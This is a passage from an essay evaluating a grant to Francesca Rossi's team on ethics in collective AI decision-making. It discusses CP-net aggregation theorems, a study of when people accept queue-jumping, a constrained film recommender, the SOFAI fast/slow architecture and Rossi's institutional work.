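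Their second theorem covers a weaker kind of agreement, in which members need only share a favourite outcome. A counterexample with eleven passengers shows that it is wrong. Six prefer the motorway and five the coast road. On the motorway, six would stop for lunch and five would not, while on the coast road everyone would stop. The vote therefore picks the motorway with lunch.

Each passenger's dictionary-style ranking of the four outcomes contains six pairs. A change of mind about the road reverses four of them, and a change of mind about lunch on the motorway reverses one. Making the motorway with lunch everyone's favourite takes five changes of mind about the road and five about lunch, or 5 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 25 reversals. The coast road with lunch takes six changes of mind about the road, or 6 × 4 = 24 reversals, so it is the nearest consensus even though the coast road lost the vote.

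A third theorem requires only that a majority share a favourite, but many groups don't meet this condition.

The theorem that still holds gives a reason to trust the vote as a summary of what the group wants. It includes no ethical priorities, so a group that wants to drive through a flooded underpass will still do so. One could compare the shared CP-net with an ethical one and apply the two thresholds to the group as if it were a single agent, but Loreggia and colleagues didn't do this.

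The shared CP-net can also be enormous, because each feature in it may depend on everything that any member considers relevant. If twenty passengers each base their lunch preference on a different yes-or-no feature, the group's table for lunch has over a million rows. The vote avoids this by using only one row per feature.

Researchers have more recently looked for a group CP-net of manageable size. In *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (2025), Ali, Ogundare and colleagues count only disagreements about pairs of outcomes that differ in a single feature, which a program can read directly from the tables. Even by this simpler measure, the best group CP-net is sometimes exponentially larger than the members' own, so no fast algorithm can always produce it.

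The researchers studied a shortcut in which the group adopts, for each feature, the member's table that disagrees least with all the others. They proved that if each member's preferences on any feature depend on at most one other feature, the total disagreement is at most 4/3 of the minimum. If the best possible group CP-net had 300 disagreements with its members, the shortcut would have at most 400. For CP-nets in general, the shortcut guarantees only that the total is at most twice the minimum, and it is an open question whether any fast algorithm can achieve 4/3.

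## Later experiments, institutions and how much the grant can be credited

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues collected the real moral judgements that the tests of the CP-net distance had lacked. The nine researchers, including Rossi, Loreggia and Mattei, chose the familiar rule against jumping a queue.

### When people accept queue-jumping

The researchers recruited 407 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a queue at a deli, outside a bathroom or at airport security. The researchers wrote 25 scenarios: 12 for the deli, 7 for the bathroom and 6 for the airport. In each, somebody wants to go straight to the front, and participants answered yes or no when asked whether that was acceptable.

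Participants also rated the consequences for the queue-jumper, for the first, middle and last person in the queue, and for the whole queue together, on a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). They also answered a question about how people would fare if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference.

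| Scenario | Wants what the queue is for? | Share who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| A customer has dropped a spoon and needs another | No | 85% |
| A traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
| A customer wants more tap water | No | 56% |
| A customer has questions about next week's catering order | No | 31% |
| A customer wants to order a sandwich | Yes | 21% |
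| A traveller's flight leaves in three hours | Yes | 19% |

These shares combine the two halves of the sample in the study's appendix. The appendix appears to count refusals. Its implied group sizes add up to 400, so it probably includes most of the people who failed the attention check.

No simple rule fits these answers. If people applied "no queue-jumping", acceptance would be low in every case. The researchers also considered a subtler rule, that you may go to the front unless you want what the queue is for. But nearly everyone lets the diabetic customer go to the front, even though that customer wants what the queue is for, and most people refuse the customer with the catering order, who doesn't want it.

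The rating about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the verdicts. Awad and colleagues concluded that people decide whether to override a rule partly by asking whether everybody could accept the exception. This adds to theories like Greene's, in which slow, deliberate thinking mostly weighs costs and benefits. However, a correlation can't show whether the rating or the verdict came first. Someone who already disapproves of the queue-jumper may rate the consequences badly for that reason.

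The researchers also concluded that people considered the cost to others and ignored the benefit to the queue-jumper, because within each scenario, participants who saw a larger benefit were generally no more likely to say yes. But need seems to matter a great deal between scenarios. Acceptance differs by 67 percentage points between a customer who wants sugar and one who wants a sandwich, although the cashier has to serve one extra customer in both cases.

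Awad and colleagues called the study descriptive ethics, meaning it records what people think is right, which may differ from what is right. Showing that a machine should copy these verdicts would require a further argument.

### A CP-net with room for circumstances

An ordinary CP-net contains only features that somebody has preferences about, with no separate place for circumstances, such as being at an airport, or for estimates of what will happen. The researchers added both and called the result a SEP-net, for scenarios, evaluation and preferences. Scenario variables depend on nothing else. Evaluation variables depend on the scenario or on each other, and preference variables, such as the verdict on queue-jumping, can depend on variables of any kind. A direct link from the location to the verdict represents a snap judgement, and a path through the evaluations represents deliberation.

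In the journal version, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) used SEP-nets to predict each participant's verdicts. The simpler of their two models takes one rating at a time. If a participant rated the effect on the first person in the queue at −10, the model finds people who gave similar ratings for the same scenario and takes their most common verdict. It repeats this for the other ratings, except the one for the queue-jumper's own benefit, and models the participant's moral judgement as a majority vote among the resulting verdicts.

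The model predicted 78.7 per cent of verdicts correctly, according to a short summary by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025). It beat three of the four standard machine learning methods they tried and tied with the best, XGBoost, while training in a fifth of the time, although they wrote that it "outperforms" standard methods. By the figures in the appendix, guessing the more common answer to each scenario would be right about 72 per cent of the time, so the ratings add roughly seven points. The model receives those ratings from the participants themselves, whereas a robot in a real queue would have to estimate them.

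### Learning limits from examples

Rossi and Mattei took a different approach with two IBM colleagues, Balakrishnan and Bouneffouf, in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (2018), which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2019. They wanted a film recommender that learns what viewers like while respecting limits set by parents. Parents may find it hard to write down their rules, so the system learns them from examples of what is and isn't allowed.

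In a teaching phase, the system tries out recommendations and a teacher marks each one as allowed or forbidden. The teacher then leaves. From that point the system sees only rewards, in the form of viewers' ratings, and only for the recommendations it makes. It picks the option with the highest value of

σ × (expected reward) + (1 − σ) × (expected compliance).

The designer sets σ between 0 and 1. At 0 the system follows only the lessons, and at 1 it follows only the rewards.

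Well-learned rules work as a hard constraint up to σ = 0.5 and as a soft one above it. If the system has learned the rules perfectly, an allowed option scores 1 for compliance and a forbidden one scores 0. The forbidden option then wins only if its reward is higher by more than (1 − σ)/σ. At σ = 0.75 this threshold is a third, so a forbidden film can still win if it is popular enough. At σ = 0.5 the threshold is 1, and no film can win by that route because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot differ by more than 1.

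The results fit this. The table shows results for 50,000 recommendations made after 100,000 lessons, averaged over five runs. The shortfall is the average reward lost compared with the best possible choice.

| System | Shortfall in reward | Forbidden recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Told the rules directly | 0.229 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 |
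| σ = 1 | about 0.18 | 27,654 |

At σ = 0.25, the system lost slightly less reward than one that knew the rules from the start. The difference is probably noise, because the second system's loss varied between 0.215 and 0.229 in tests that should have been equivalent for it.

For the lessons in the table, the system made recommendations at random. When it instead used a standard learning strategy that favours options that have gone well before, it still made 542 forbidden recommendations at σ = 0.25 after the same number of lessons. Presumably a learner that avoids forbidden options sees too few of them to learn exactly where the limits are.

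The film ratings came from real viewers, but Balakrishnan and colleagues assigned the viewers' ages at random and invented the rules, such as no horror films for teenagers. In a second test, they used patient data on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, but added two made-up patient characteristics and a rule against prescribing the drug to anyone with both. At σ = 0.25, after 50,000 lessons, the system still made about 75 errors per 1,000 decisions. The researchers considered this a good result for a difficult dataset, but no hospital would accept that error rate.

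Rossi and Mattei mention an extension to multi-step tasks, in which a program switches between a policy learned from rewards and others learned from examples. Noothigattu, who had also led the work on voting with Moral Machine data, was the extension's lead author.

### Thinking fast and slow

The recommender learns its preferences and its ethics by the same method. In the keynote talk *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, Rossi and Loreggia (2019) asked whether different methods would suit the two better. They drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. In a machine, a learned component might handle preferences quickly while a slower logical component checked the ethics. The logical component's solutions would also help train the learned one.

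Rossi and others at IBM and several universities developed this into an architecture called SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI". A fast solver proposes an answer from experience, and a "metacognitive" module decides whether to accept it or use a slow solver that reasons step by step. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, October 2025) reported a test in which the system had to find its way through an environment with constraints. The combination made better decisions than either solver alone and used fewer resources. Rossi, Loreggia, Mattei and Venable, who had designed the CP-net distance together, all co-wrote the paper.

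*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) applies the architecture to language models, using an ordinary model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. Earlier versions typically chose one solver for each problem, but this one is meant to have the two work together over several rounds. In September 2026, *Dual Process Motion Planning* applied the same approach to planning a machine's movements.

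SOFAI resembles the design that Greene and colleagues sketched in 2016, in which a higher level chooses between simple rules and rough estimates. This may be because both draw on psychological theories of two kinds of thinking. The tests of SOFAI measure how well and how efficiently it solves problems, so they don't show that it would behave more ethically.

### What became of collective decisions

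The grant was for collective decision-making, but all these experiments concern a single decision-maker. The queue study predicts one person's verdict at a time, and the recommender has one teacher and one designer. SOFAI has several components, but they all serve the same goal.

In 2018, Rossi and Mattei described the 2016 paper as an "initial overall approach" and asked how to get from there to concrete mechanisms for teams of people and machines. They wanted to know how a team should divide up a task that has ethical limits, and whether an AI system could advise its human colleagues on observing those limits.

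They also pointed out that a group of well-behaved systems may not be well behaved as a whole. Suppose two care robots each have a daily limit on how much of a medicine they may give a patient. If neither knows about the other, the patient can get a double dose without either robot breaking its rule. Rossi and Mattei thought it would be ideal if safe parts always made a safe whole, but more realistic to hope that engineers could at least learn something about the whole from the behaviour of its parts.

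Another open problem was how to combine written rules with learned preferences, since most existing systems used the same formalism for both. They wanted scientific associations such as AAAI to bring in social scientists, consumer groups and the people affected.

Collective decision-making has since become a practical problem for AI developers, who train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers and have to combine the preferences of raters who disagree. Since 2024, Conitzer, Russell and others have argued that social choice theory should guide how developers do this. The original worry of Rossi's team applies here too, because a majority of raters may prefer a harmful answer. This overlap is weak evidence that the grant influenced the later work, since computational social choice was an established field before 2015 and Conitzer and Russell each had an FLI grant of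 their own.

### Rossi's institutional work

Rossi had much more visible success in building institutions. According to *Francesca Rossi*, a profile on IBM's news site, she led the company's part in founding the Partnership on AI, in which companies, universities and non-profits discuss good practice, and formed IBM's internal AI ethics board. The other founding members of the Partnership, which has no regulatory power, were Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, and Google with its subsidiary DeepMind.

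She also chaired the AAAI conference in 2020 and later served as the association's president. She sits on the steering committee of AIES, where the team had presented its two-threshold procedure, and chaired the conference in 2023, according to IBM Research's *Francesca Rossi*. SNF Nostos' *Francesca Rossi*, a speaker's biography for a 2026 event, lists her as IBM's Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance and co-chair of its Responsible Tech board.

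The grant overlapped with some of this. In the January 2017 slides about the project, Rossi advertised the Partnership to anyone interested in "joining forces" and invited papers for a new section on AI and society in the *Journal of AI Research*. But the grant probably didn't start it. Rossi told IBM that a year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, among scholars from the arts and humanities, had prompted her to think about ethical questions in AI. She joined IBM after that year, in 2015, and was on FLI's advisory board before the award. The Radcliffe year therefore explains her later career better than the grant does, and it also explains the grant.

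### How much credit the grant deserves

By the time of Open Philanthropy's eighteen-month review, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the whole programme and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. It considered nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. It mostly avoided naming projects so as not to harm reputations unfairly, and it did not give an assessment of Rossi's.

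It had also become more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Rossi's project could be suspected of this, because she and Venable had published a book on preferences with a third author in 2011, and their proposal was to adapt such tools to ethics. The mathematics of the distance between CP-nets would interest specialists in preferences even without the application to ethics.

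On the other hand, the project brought in people and subjects that ordinary research on preferences would not have included. A psychologist and a legal philosopher helped write its first paper. By January 2017 the team had four publications, though one was for a workshop and another accompanied an invited talk. Rossi's slides also list a review by Tasioulas of ethical principles for driverless cars and two new university courses from 2016, Venable's on ethics for AI and Greene's on the evolution of morality "from primordial soup to superintelligent machines".

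The collaboration across disciplines seems to have been brief. Computer scientists wrote the technical papers on their own from 2017. Other psychologists later worked on the queue study, which Greene influenced through his published theory.

Acknowledgements only partly show what the grant paid for. The 2016 paper and the 2017 workshop paper thank FLI, so the grant supported them at least in part, but the researchers might have written them without it. The recommender preprint and the CP-net distance papers don't mention the grant, but that doesn't prove they received no support from it. The biography in Rossi and Loreggia's May 2019 keynote paper still described Loreggia as a postdoctoral researcher on a project funded by FLI. He was the first author of the distance papers, so the grant may well have paid for some of the time he spent on them.

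The grant is unlikely to have directly funded most of the later work, since the awards were for up to three years from 2015 and the queue study collected its data in 2020. The recommender dates from 2018, but all four of its authors gave IBM as their affiliation, which suggests that IBM paid for it. The studies are connected to the grant mostly through people. Loreggia, for example, later worked on both the queue study and SOFAI.
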